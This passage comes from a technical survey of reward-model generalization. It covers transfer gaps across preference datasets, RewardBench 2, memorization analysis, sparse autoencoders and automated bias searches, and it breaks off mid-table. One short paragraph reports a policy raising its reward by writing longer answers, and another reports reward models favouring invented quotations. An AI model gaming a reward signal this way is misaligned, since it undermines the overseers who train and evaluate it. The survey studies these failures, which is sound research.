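All three measures are relative to the teacher, so a positive value does not mean the model is usable. The Naive student's AOG on Anthropic Helpful is positive, yet its accuracy there is only 4.4 points above chance. The NTS penalty also counts each point lost on the source as heavily as a point gained on the target, which is a choice about what matters. A developer using the model only on prompts like those in Anthropic Helpful would prefer the SEAM student, which outscored even the gold-label model there.

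Le and colleagues also report an older measure, performance gap recovered, which divides the student's gain over the teacher by the gold-label model's gain over the teacher. Unlike a difference in accuracy, this ratio becomes unstable when the gold-label model barely beats the teacher. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gold-label Qwen model beat the teacher by only 0.08 points, while one student beat the teacher by 1.23 points, which gave a performance gap recovered of 1,537%.

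### Separating the source–target gap from the effect of weak labels

A student trained on weak labels from another dataset has two disadvantages compared with a model trained on the target's gold labels. Le and colleagues separate them by inserting the gold-label model from the source between the two. If $m_S^{\text{gt}}$ is the strong model trained on the source's gold labels and $m_S^{\text{w2s}}$ the one trained on weak labels, then

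$$A(m_T^{\text{gt}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{w2s}},T) = \underbrace{A(m_T^{\text{gt}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{gt}},T)}_{\text{source–target gap}} + \underbrace{A(m_S^{\text{gt}},T) - A(m_S^{\text{w2s}},T)}_{\text{effect of weak labels}}$$

The total gap is 72.64 − 54.42 = 18.22 points for the Naive Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The source–target gap accounts for 11.66 points and weak labels account for the other 6.56.

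The source–target gap averages 5.22 points across both model families and all 24 combinations of source and target. Weak labels add 1.15 points to the shortfall for the Naive method and 2.83 for SEAM, but only 0.23 for ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' method, which keeps hidden states close to the pretrained model's. Most of the shortfall therefore exists without weak labels, so a developer who trains on human preferences should expect it too.

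The results behind these averages vary widely. The source–target gap, calculated from the full accuracy results, is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is low because of the four negative gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF, and would be 5.9 without that dataset as a target. The results behind the Naive method's 1.15 are also uneven. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 contributes about two-fifths of the total, and in nine of the 24 cases the student with weak labels did better than the one with gold labels.

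The source–target gap includes any real differences in what the two datasets' annotators wanted, so it doesn't measure artifacts alone. Le and colleagues point out that their datasets differ in prompts, responses and labelling policy at once.

### Transfer in other experiments

In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found gaps of a similar size in an earlier experiment. They trained each model on one of five datasets, three about chat and two about safety, then tested it on the other datasets in the same group and on related parts of RewardBench. They compared standard reward models with models trained by DPO, whose output probabilities can be converted into rewards. Their own method, HAF, trains a reward head and a text-generating output layer on the same backbone. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over the target datasets.

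| Trained on | Other datasets: standard | HAF | DPO | RewardBench: standard | HAF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca Human Pref (chat) | 63.8% | 72.2% | 59.5% | 58.8% | 91.6% | 38.2% |
| Chatbot Arena (chat) | 64.0% | 63.3% | 53.7% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 75.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful (chat) | 67.6% | 67.4% | 53.2% | 80.7% | 82.4% | 18.9% |
| Beaver Safe (safety) | 70.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
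| Anthropic Harmless (safety) | 74.3% | 76.7% | 71.0% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 68.2% |

The transfer gap is how far a model scores below a model trained on the target dataset. On Beaver Safe, the standard model trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 74.3% and the model trained on Beaver Safe itself scores 80.8%, a gap of 6.5 points. Averaged over all five sources, the gap is about five points, close to Le and colleagues' 5.22, even though the models and most of the datasets differ.

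On average, HAF beats the standard models by 2.3 points on the other datasets and by 7.8 points on RewardBench. The model trained on Alpaca Human Pref accounts for most of both gains. Without it, the RewardBench gain would be 1.6 points.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that DPO models keep some ability to judge unfamiliar data, although the paper concludes that nearly all their results are close to 50% and that they have lost this ability entirely. On safety data the DPO models stay well above chance. On the chat part of RewardBench, the model trained on Anthropic Helpful is right 18.9% of the time, so reversing its choices would give 81.1%. It has learned a strong rule that favours the wrong response on this data. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to DPO models favouring responses in their own style and misjudging unusually short or long ones, which fits these results better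 than a loss of ability.

Transfer can fail completely when tastes differ. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes models that judge which of two jokes is funnier. A model trained on Reddit data scored 83% on Reddit but 52% and 51% on two other humour datasets, no better than guessing. The model trained on ScaleAI, one of those two datasets, scored 72% on Reddit and only 64% on its own dataset, which again reflects the datasets' difficulty more than transfer. These models take both jokes as input together, whereas a reward model scores each response separately. Versions that scored each joke separately did worse in almost every test, and one got only 45% on its own dataset.

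Transfer gaps also appear on tasks with correct answers, where differences in taste matter much less. *MASPRM* (2025) used a Bradley–Terry loss to train models that score the intermediate steps of several cooperating AI agents, and used the scores to guide a search for the final answer. Moving a scoring model between two mathematics datasets lowered answer accuracy by 3.9 to 9.3 points, and moving it between two datasets on knowledge and reading lowered it by 3.7 to 6.1. The average loss across these transfers was 5.8 points. However, searches guided by the transferred models were 7.6 points more accurate than searches guided by the agents' own probabilities, so a reward model with a transfer gap can still be useful.

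### RewardBench 2 and unseen prompts

Many developers test on a public benchmark instead of training a model for every target. The benchmark score can overstate how well a reward model will do on new data if the model has already seen the benchmark's prompts or if the benchmark's preference pairs share shortcuts with the training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) warns that memorised dataset-specific shortcuts can inflate evaluation results.

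To keep most of the material unfamiliar, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) drew about 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. In five of the six subject areas, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one of the correct ones.

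Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Unseen prompts may contribute to the drop. The format also lowers scores, because a model must rank the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would do this only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The new benchmark also has harder subjects. The highest-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on instructions with precise constraints, such as answering without the letter "u".

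Scores on the original and new versions of the benchmark agreed less well for models released by other developers than for models Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. This is a more specific sign of overfitting, and the researchers suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the original version.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for simple features that predict which responses a dataset labels as correct, and the search found some in RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, which tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting dominated the results. In the Ties subset, a length feature doubled the odds that a response was preferred. In the subset for precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. The search examined only the benchmark's labels, so it shows that shortcuts are available but not that any reward model uses them.

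The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow varied preferences instead of applying one general standard. It has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The best of the 24 reward models tested picked the right response 49.3% of the time.

### How far accuracy predicts results in use

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. A single language model wrote all the responses, so the experiment does not show whether the correlation would hold for responses from other models.

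When two reward models differ only slightly in pairwise accuracy, the more accurate one can still be worse at picking the best of several responses. Le and colleagues measured both for Naive students on UltraFeedback. The student trained on Anthropic Helpful ranked slightly more pairs correctly than the one trained on HelpSteer3 (70.3% against 69.6%), but picked the best of four responses slightly less often (44.2% against 45.2%).

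Accuracy predicts the results of RLHF much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced language models of about the same quality, as long as their training matched the language model's.

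High-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model at all when their training setup did not match the language model's. The mismatch with the largest effect was building the reward model on a different fine-tuned version of Llama from the one being trained, even though both versions came from the same pretrained model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also caused a large drop in performance. This prompt mismatch is a form of domain shift that no general benchmark can detect, because it depends on the prompts each developer uses. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a successful reward model to their own setup instead of downloading the model with the highest score.

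Other experiments agree that accuracy is an unreliable guide to RLHF, though the strength of the relationship varies with the benchmark:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench gave worse results.
- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models for RLHF in several languages. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results. Accuracy on CARE, a new benchmark closer to the task, explained over 60%.
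- *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and RLHF results, for reward models that write out a judgement. All of these models scored between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. A stricter score, which also checked the reasons the models gave, had a correlation of 0.95.

This is partly because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful in RLHF, while others steer the language model towards bad responses. Weighting errors by their expected harm usually improved the prediction, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

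Optimisation can also exploit an artifact that hardly affects accuracy, as in the worked example with the heading. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a likely case. A language model trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The report concludes that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more for RLHF than its RewardBench score.

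## Finding which features of the source the reward model has learned

A transfer gap does not show which features of the source caused the reward model's errors. Researchers can look for these features in the dataset, but may find some that the model never learned, or they can examine the model's scores, which may show biases that did not come from the dataset. They can also train the same reward model many times on different parts of one dataset and compare the results, but this takes more compute.

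### Counterfactual memorization

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova measured how much a reward model's judgement of a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They averaged the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen response over models that had trained on the pair, and subtracted the average over models that had not:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)\;\big|\;\text{pair in training set}\big]}_{\text{training memorization (TM)}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)\;\big|\;\text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{test generalization (TG)}}$$

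The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorization (CM). These invented values show how to read it:

| Pair | TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The models favour the chosen response in pair A only after training on it, so they have memorized it. They rank pair B correctly with or without training on it, because they learned enough from other pairs. They get pair C wrong even after training on it. Pairs B and C have the same CM, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed TM and TG separately.

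The study used two datasets in which people talked to chatbots and judged the responses to their own prompts. The PRISM dataset has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models and scored each from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then wrote all the later responses. Community, the English part of the Community Alignment dataset, has 137,000 pairs from people in India and the United States. A single model wrote all the responses and was prompted to make them differ, and people picked the best of four.

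For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 25 different subsets, so that each pair was in 20 training sets and held out of five. They held out all of a person's pairs together so the models could not learn that person's taste from other choices. To study memorization, they trained for three epochs, although validation accuracy was highest after one. The extra training lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on the PRISM dataset and from 72% to 69% on Community. A developer who stops at the best validation score should therefore expect less memorization than they measured.

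To find out what memorized pairs have in common, they automatically annotated each response for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, refusal and flattery. They added information from the datasets' records, such as which model wrote the response and the annotator's education level. A small neural network then predicted each pair's TM, TG or CM from the differences between the chosen and rejected response.

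They divided each prediction among the features with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, over all the orders in which one could add the features. The values for a pair sum to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction:

$$\hat y_i = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for pair $i$, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_{ij}$ is the Shapley value of feature $j$.

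The features explained 56% of the variation in TM on the PRISM dataset and 63% on Community, compared with 52% and 38% for TG, and 39% and 33% for CM. Most of the variation in memorization is unexplained, though some of that is probably noise, since each TG value is an average over only five models.

### What the reward models memorized

The table gives the average size of the Shapley values for five groups of features. The values are on the regression's own scale, so they are useful only for comparison.

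| Feature group | PRISM dataset: TM | TG | CM | Community: TM | TG | CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Strength of the person's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Annotator's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

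The reward models memorized large-margin pairs, in which the annotator strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since a good reward model would apply general rules to obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones. They suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss encourages this memorization, because widening the reward difference on a clear pair is a safe way to lower the loss.

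However, "easy" describes the person's decision better than the model's task. On the PRISM dataset, TG hardly changed with the margin except at the extremes, so the models could not recognise most of these pairs as clear without having trained on them. The training loss for PRISM also included the size of the margin, which may have contributed to the effect. The pattern was the same for Community, where the loss did not include the margin. But people in Community gave no scores, so the researchers had to estimate margins from prompts that several people had answered, and only about 2% of prompts were ready-made ones that several people were likely to answer.

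On the PRISM dataset, the identity of the language model that wrote the response had the largest Shapley values. The reward models' input did not include the language models' names, so the reward models must have relied on style or other traces in the text. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking. When a usually preferred language model lost a comparison, the reward models were moderately less accurate if they had trained on that pair and much less accurate if they had not. This suggests that they learned which language models usually win and memorized the exceptions.

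Some writers do give better answers, so favouring them is not wholly an artifact. On its own, the writer's identity predicted only 2% of the variation in CM, compared with 21% for the margin, so its large Shapley values depend on how it combines with other features. However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that five high-quality reward models were biased toward the styles of particular models, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the PRISM dataset.

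On Community, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ noticeably from the others in their English or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorized a trait of that wave. However, education and recruitment wave overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in this data, and the models may instead have done worse because they saw too few people with these preferences.

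The reward models also applied simple rules too widely. Length and complexity influenced TG more than TM, so the models relied on them more for unfamiliar pairs. They ranked unseen pairs well when the chosen response was longer or more complex, and had to memorize pairs in which it was not. They also favored responses that did what the user asked, and memorized cases in which people preferred a refusal. In a separate analysis of the PRISM dataset, the most memorized pairs tended to have very short chosen responses, some only one word long.

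These results are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues say that proving causation would require controlled changes to the models' internal representations. The models were also small. A check with Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results on the PRISM dataset, but most reward models in use are larger.

CM also misses artifacts that work throughout the source, which matters for transfer. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so such an artifact raises TM and TG equally and leaves CM near zero. In the earlier example with the heading, most pairs that the artifact ranks correctly would look like pair B. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on response models or groups of users that are absent from training, which would expose such artifacts more directly.

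### Hiding part of the input

A check that takes much less work is to remove a part of the input that a sound judgement requires. If the reward model still ranks pairs well, the remaining input must contain enough cues to predict the labels.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests multimodal reward models, which score responses to questions about images. Li, Wen and colleagues trained models on three datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss, then repeated the training or testing without the images. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from each model's own source.

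| Training input | Test input | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Image and text | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Image and text | Text only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model that never saw an image lost only 1.2 points on average on questions about images. Models trained with images also did almost as well when tested without them, so seeing images in training did not stop them from learning cues in the text. The standard models' average accuracy fell from 91.4% on their own source to 68.1% on the other datasets. The POVID model had perfect accuracy on its own source but scored 47.8% on one of the other datasets.

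The cause is clearest in POVID. Its creators made the rejected responses by inserting false details into standard answers. The inserted text often described things the question had not asked about, and the models learned to penalise such descriptions. When Li and colleagues slightly edited two responses so that this cue no longer helped, both the standard and the text-only model preferred the wrong one. Length was only a small part of the problem, since text-only accuracy fell only slightly on test sets where the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter.

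Li and colleagues then split the target pairs by whether the text-only model ranked them correctly. The standard model's accuracy was 39.5 points higher on the pairs the text-only model got right than on the rest. Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts largely determine the standard model's scores. Some of the 39.5-point gap would exist anyway, because two models with the same starting weights and training pairs tend to make the same mistakes.

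A developer can test whether an ordinary reward model uses the prompt by removing it or swapping it with another pair's prompt, since a good judgement normally depends on what the user asked. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) predicted people's choices in seven preference datasets from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Including the prompt in the embedded text did not consistently improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that responses often reveal what the user wanted, as when an answer begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. Their predictor was linear, so a reward model might use the prompt in ways that their predictor could not.

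High accuracy when the reward model sees only the response suggests an artifact but does not prove one, because incoherent text is bad whatever the prompt was. Low accuracy does not rule out artifacts, because some involve the prompt. For example, a model can detect that a response agrees with the user's opinion only if it sees that opinion. The test can also show that cues exist but not identify them.

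### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can suggest names for the cues. It is a small neural network that learns a list of features and learns to describe each item in a dataset with only a few of them.

Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe how the two responses in a pair differ. They computed an embedding of each response and subtracted one from the other to get a difference $d$ of 1,536 numbers, none of which means anything to a person. An encoder turns $d$ into a list of feature values $z$ and sets all but the strongest to zero. A decoder then tries to reconstruct $d$ from those that remain:

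$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(d - b)\big), \qquad \hat d = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert d - \hat d\rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the embedding space. Because only a few features may be active at once, reconstruction error is lowest when each feature represents a kind of difference that recurs across many pairs. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active per pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of the feature and negative when the second does.

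The features have no names, so for each one Movva and colleagues showed a language model five pairs with high values and asked what distinguished the responses. A second language model then applied the proposed description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions that did not match the feature's values. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

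Predicting the labels from these few features achieved, on average, 67% of the improvement over guessing that a reward model trained on the same dataset achieved. In a part of Community Alignment where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

The clearest likely artifact was in Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model could easily learn to penalise the topic itself and then give low scores to good answers to questions about the environment. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty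 or deflecting lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 14 points. Annotators may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise all expressions of uncertainty.

The method also shows which preferences a reward model can learn from a dataset. Responses in the PRISM dataset differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ more in topic and values. Developers can run this part of the analysis before paying for labels, to find the kind of coverage gaps that connectivity measures.

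Movva and colleagues' features describe the dataset, so they are candidates for what a reward model might have learned. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's own hidden states, taken from three-quarters of the way through its layers. The reward model had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and the researchers ranked them by

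$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are feature $i$'s total activity over the chosen and rejected responses, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o judged the highest-ranked features to be much more relevant to safety than randomly sampled ones.

Shi and colleagues then discarded features that separated chosen from rejected responses but had little to do with safety. Someone looking for artifacts would keep those features. A high score does not prove that a feature affects the reward, because the reward head may not use every difference represented in the model's hidden states. Testing for an effect requires changing the feature and observing the reward, which is also the basis of methods that edit artifacts out of a reward model.

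Sparse autoencoders also do not reliably produce a complete and stable list of features. Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing Movva and colleagues' features, even after trying several embedding models and settings. Many of their features had nearly identical descriptions. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) made an early attempt to find the features behind a reward model's scores in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, and reported that they had not found all the relevant ones. A feature's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the reward model does not use it.

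### Automated searches for biases

Other methods test a suspected bias by editing responses and observing how the reward changes. They need only the reward model's inputs and scores, and language models can carry out most of the steps.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for features that a reward model favours but a good judge would not. For a feature $A$, they measured the average change in reward

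$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

where $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are versions of one response with and without the feature. They counted the feature as a bias if $R(A)$ was positive and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, preferred the version with the feature less than half the time. The search has five steps:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
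2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes features that might explain high scores.
3. A rewriting model adds each feature to responses or removes it, changing as little else as possible.
4. The program keeps the features with the best combination of a high $R(A)$ and a low rating from the judge, and a language model proposes variations on them. Steps 3 and 4 repeat several times.
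5. Three different rewriting models test the surviving features on new prompts.

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model on RewardBench 2. They found 17 candidate biases, ten of which held up on a final set of unseen prompts. The oddest, which a human would be unlikely to think of testing, was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. The search first tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then repeated words, which lowered it more, and then extra spaces, which raised it.

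More worryingly, the search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with invented quotations from officials. The researchers then tested invented details in general, which raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Biases could also depend on the prompt. Lists raised the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, so an average over all prompts can hide a strong bias on some.

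What counts as a bias depends on the judge. One of the ten was a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing distress, which many people would consider reasonable advice. The search can also miss biases. When Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model, the proposal step rarely found features that appeared in nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers. The full search found candidates in only seven of 20 topics. The models that rewrite answers may also change more than the intended feature. Using three different models reduces this risk but does not rule it out.

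In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices directly. Given two responses, the explainer lists behaviours that might have earned one of them a higher reward. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. They then trained the explainer with DPO to prefer explanations that had passed both tests.

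Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests after this training, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without special training. Most fluent explanations of a reward model's behaviour are therefore wrong or at least unconfirmed, since a poor rewrite may also cause a failed test. A developer should test any such explanation before acting on it.

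### Tracing a bias to the source

A feature that predicts the labels in a dataset may have no effect on a model trained on that dataset. *UNMASK* shows this for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, for example, the word "never" predicted contradiction. The researchers took ten such cues from the data and edited them out of test examples without changing the correct answer. Removing a cue lowered the probability of the answer associated with it for nine of the ten cues in BERT, but for only six in RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, none of the cues they found in the data affected the model.

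*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's biases come from the pretrained language model it is built on. Neither Wang and colleagues' search nor He and colleagues' explainer separates these biases from those learned from preference pairs, so a researcher using either method could mistakenly blame the dataset for an inherited bias.

To tell whether a reward model learned a preference from its source or from its pretrained model, a developer can train two reward models from the same pretrained model on different sources and score the same edited responses with both. Rewards have no fixed scale, so the developer first divides each model's change in reward by the typical difference between the rewards it gives two responses. If adding a heading raises the reward in both models, the likely cause is the pretrained model or something the two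 datasets share. If it raises the reward in only one, and headings also predict the labels in that model's source, the likely cause is the source. Repeating the training with other random seeds helps rule out differences that arose by chance.

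## Separating the effects of prompts, responses, generators and annotators

Two preference datasets usually differ in their prompts, their responses, the models that wrote the responses and the people who judged them. Any of these differences could cause a transfer gap, so researchers have run experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

Movva and colleagues describe how a preference dataset arises as a product of three distributions:

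$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, \ell) = \Pr(x)\;\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\;\Pr(\ell \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

Someone writes a prompt $x$, one or more generators write the responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, and an annotator gives the pair a label $\ell$. A shift in inputs changes the prompts or the responses, but not the label an annotator would give a particular pair. A shift in labelling policy changes that label.

A reward model that learned the right features from the source could still rank target pairs correctly if only the inputs shift, but those features will misrank some pairs if the labelling policy shifts. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no learning method can withstand arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels, so a model needs new labelled examples from the target.

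An artifact can make a change in inputs look like a change in annotators' standards. Suppose annotators reward correct answers in both datasets, but most of the correct answers in the source came from a strong model that often uses headings. Headings then predict the label in the source but not in the target. A reward model that cannot check correctness cannot distinguish this from a change in the annotators' taste for headings.

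### Changing prompts and responses separately

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model trained on comparisons between two summaries of an English text. They machine-translated the text (the prompt), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, German or Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages.

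| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the prompt. The three languages gave similar results.

Calibration error measures how far the reward model's confidence is from its accuracy. Its confidence in a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it prefers. The researchers sorted pairs into ten bins by confidence, then averaged the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Translated responses increased the calibration error, while translated prompts slightly reduced it.

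In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. Changing the responses again hurt performance more than changing the prompts. When only a few words in the responses were changed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. As more words changed, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on normal text. A developer therefore cannot rely on low confidence to detect responses that differ only moderately from the training data. The translated text behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, which is in the overconfident range.

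Changing the prompt had a small effect, probably because the reward model was judging the summaries largely on their own. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, although nobody can check a summary's accuracy without the original text. The small effect therefore does not show that the model handles unfamiliar prompts well. Translation may also have erased some differences between two summaries, which would make any judge less accurate. These results come from one small model and one task, and the ratio between the two effects may differ elsewhere.

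Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested more realistic changes to prompts and responses. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same people judging both. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3, and had GPT-4 label them by UltraFeedback's original procedure. A developer can copy this design, since it changes the inputs realistically while keeping the labelling policy the same.

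### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the rewards alone, with a formula called the energy score:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}\big)$$

The score is high when both rewards are low. The idea comes from classifiers, which tend to give lower raw outputs to examples unlike their training data.

AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The energy score reached 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% when both were translated. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 60% to 72% of the other. The score is too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a particular judgement, though a change in its average might still be a useful warning about a whole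 dataset.

The Bradley–Terry loss also gives little reason to trust this score. Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 produce an energy score of −1.81, while rewards of −1.5 and −2.5 produce 1.19. Both pairs have the same loss because their rewards differ by the same amount, so training does not directly determine the level that the detector measures. The detector can therefore flag two familiar but bad responses as unfamiliar because their rewards are low, and miss an unfamiliar response that earns a high reward through an artifact.

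### One pair of generators or many

Some developers create preference pairs without a judge by having a large model write every chosen response and a smaller one write every rejected response. This method relies on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a pair is good enough for training if its two responses differ enough in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the artifacts this method produces.

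Let $p_c$ be the share of the large model's responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share of the smaller model's. If the models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature and guesses when it cannot decide will pick the chosen response with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the large model uses bold text in 70% of responses and the small one in 30%, the rule is right 70% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't change this. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem. If one model uses more bold text in mathematics and the other uses more in code, the overall difference may be zero, but a reward model can still learn a separate rule for each subject.

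When the pairs come from many generators, the formula uses the average of $p_c - p_r$ over all pairs. Differences in opposite directions cancel, and the rule's accuracy falls towards 50%. It stays higher if the feature correlates with quality across the generators, for instance because stronger models generally write longer answers.

To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a dataset for training OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, and generated new responses. They then used DPO to train several other models on the resulting data. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, across seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The "one pair" column averages the gains from five datasets, each made with a different pair of generators.

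| Model trained | One pair | Seven of the same generators, pooled | Nine generators, pooled | Original data, ranked by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
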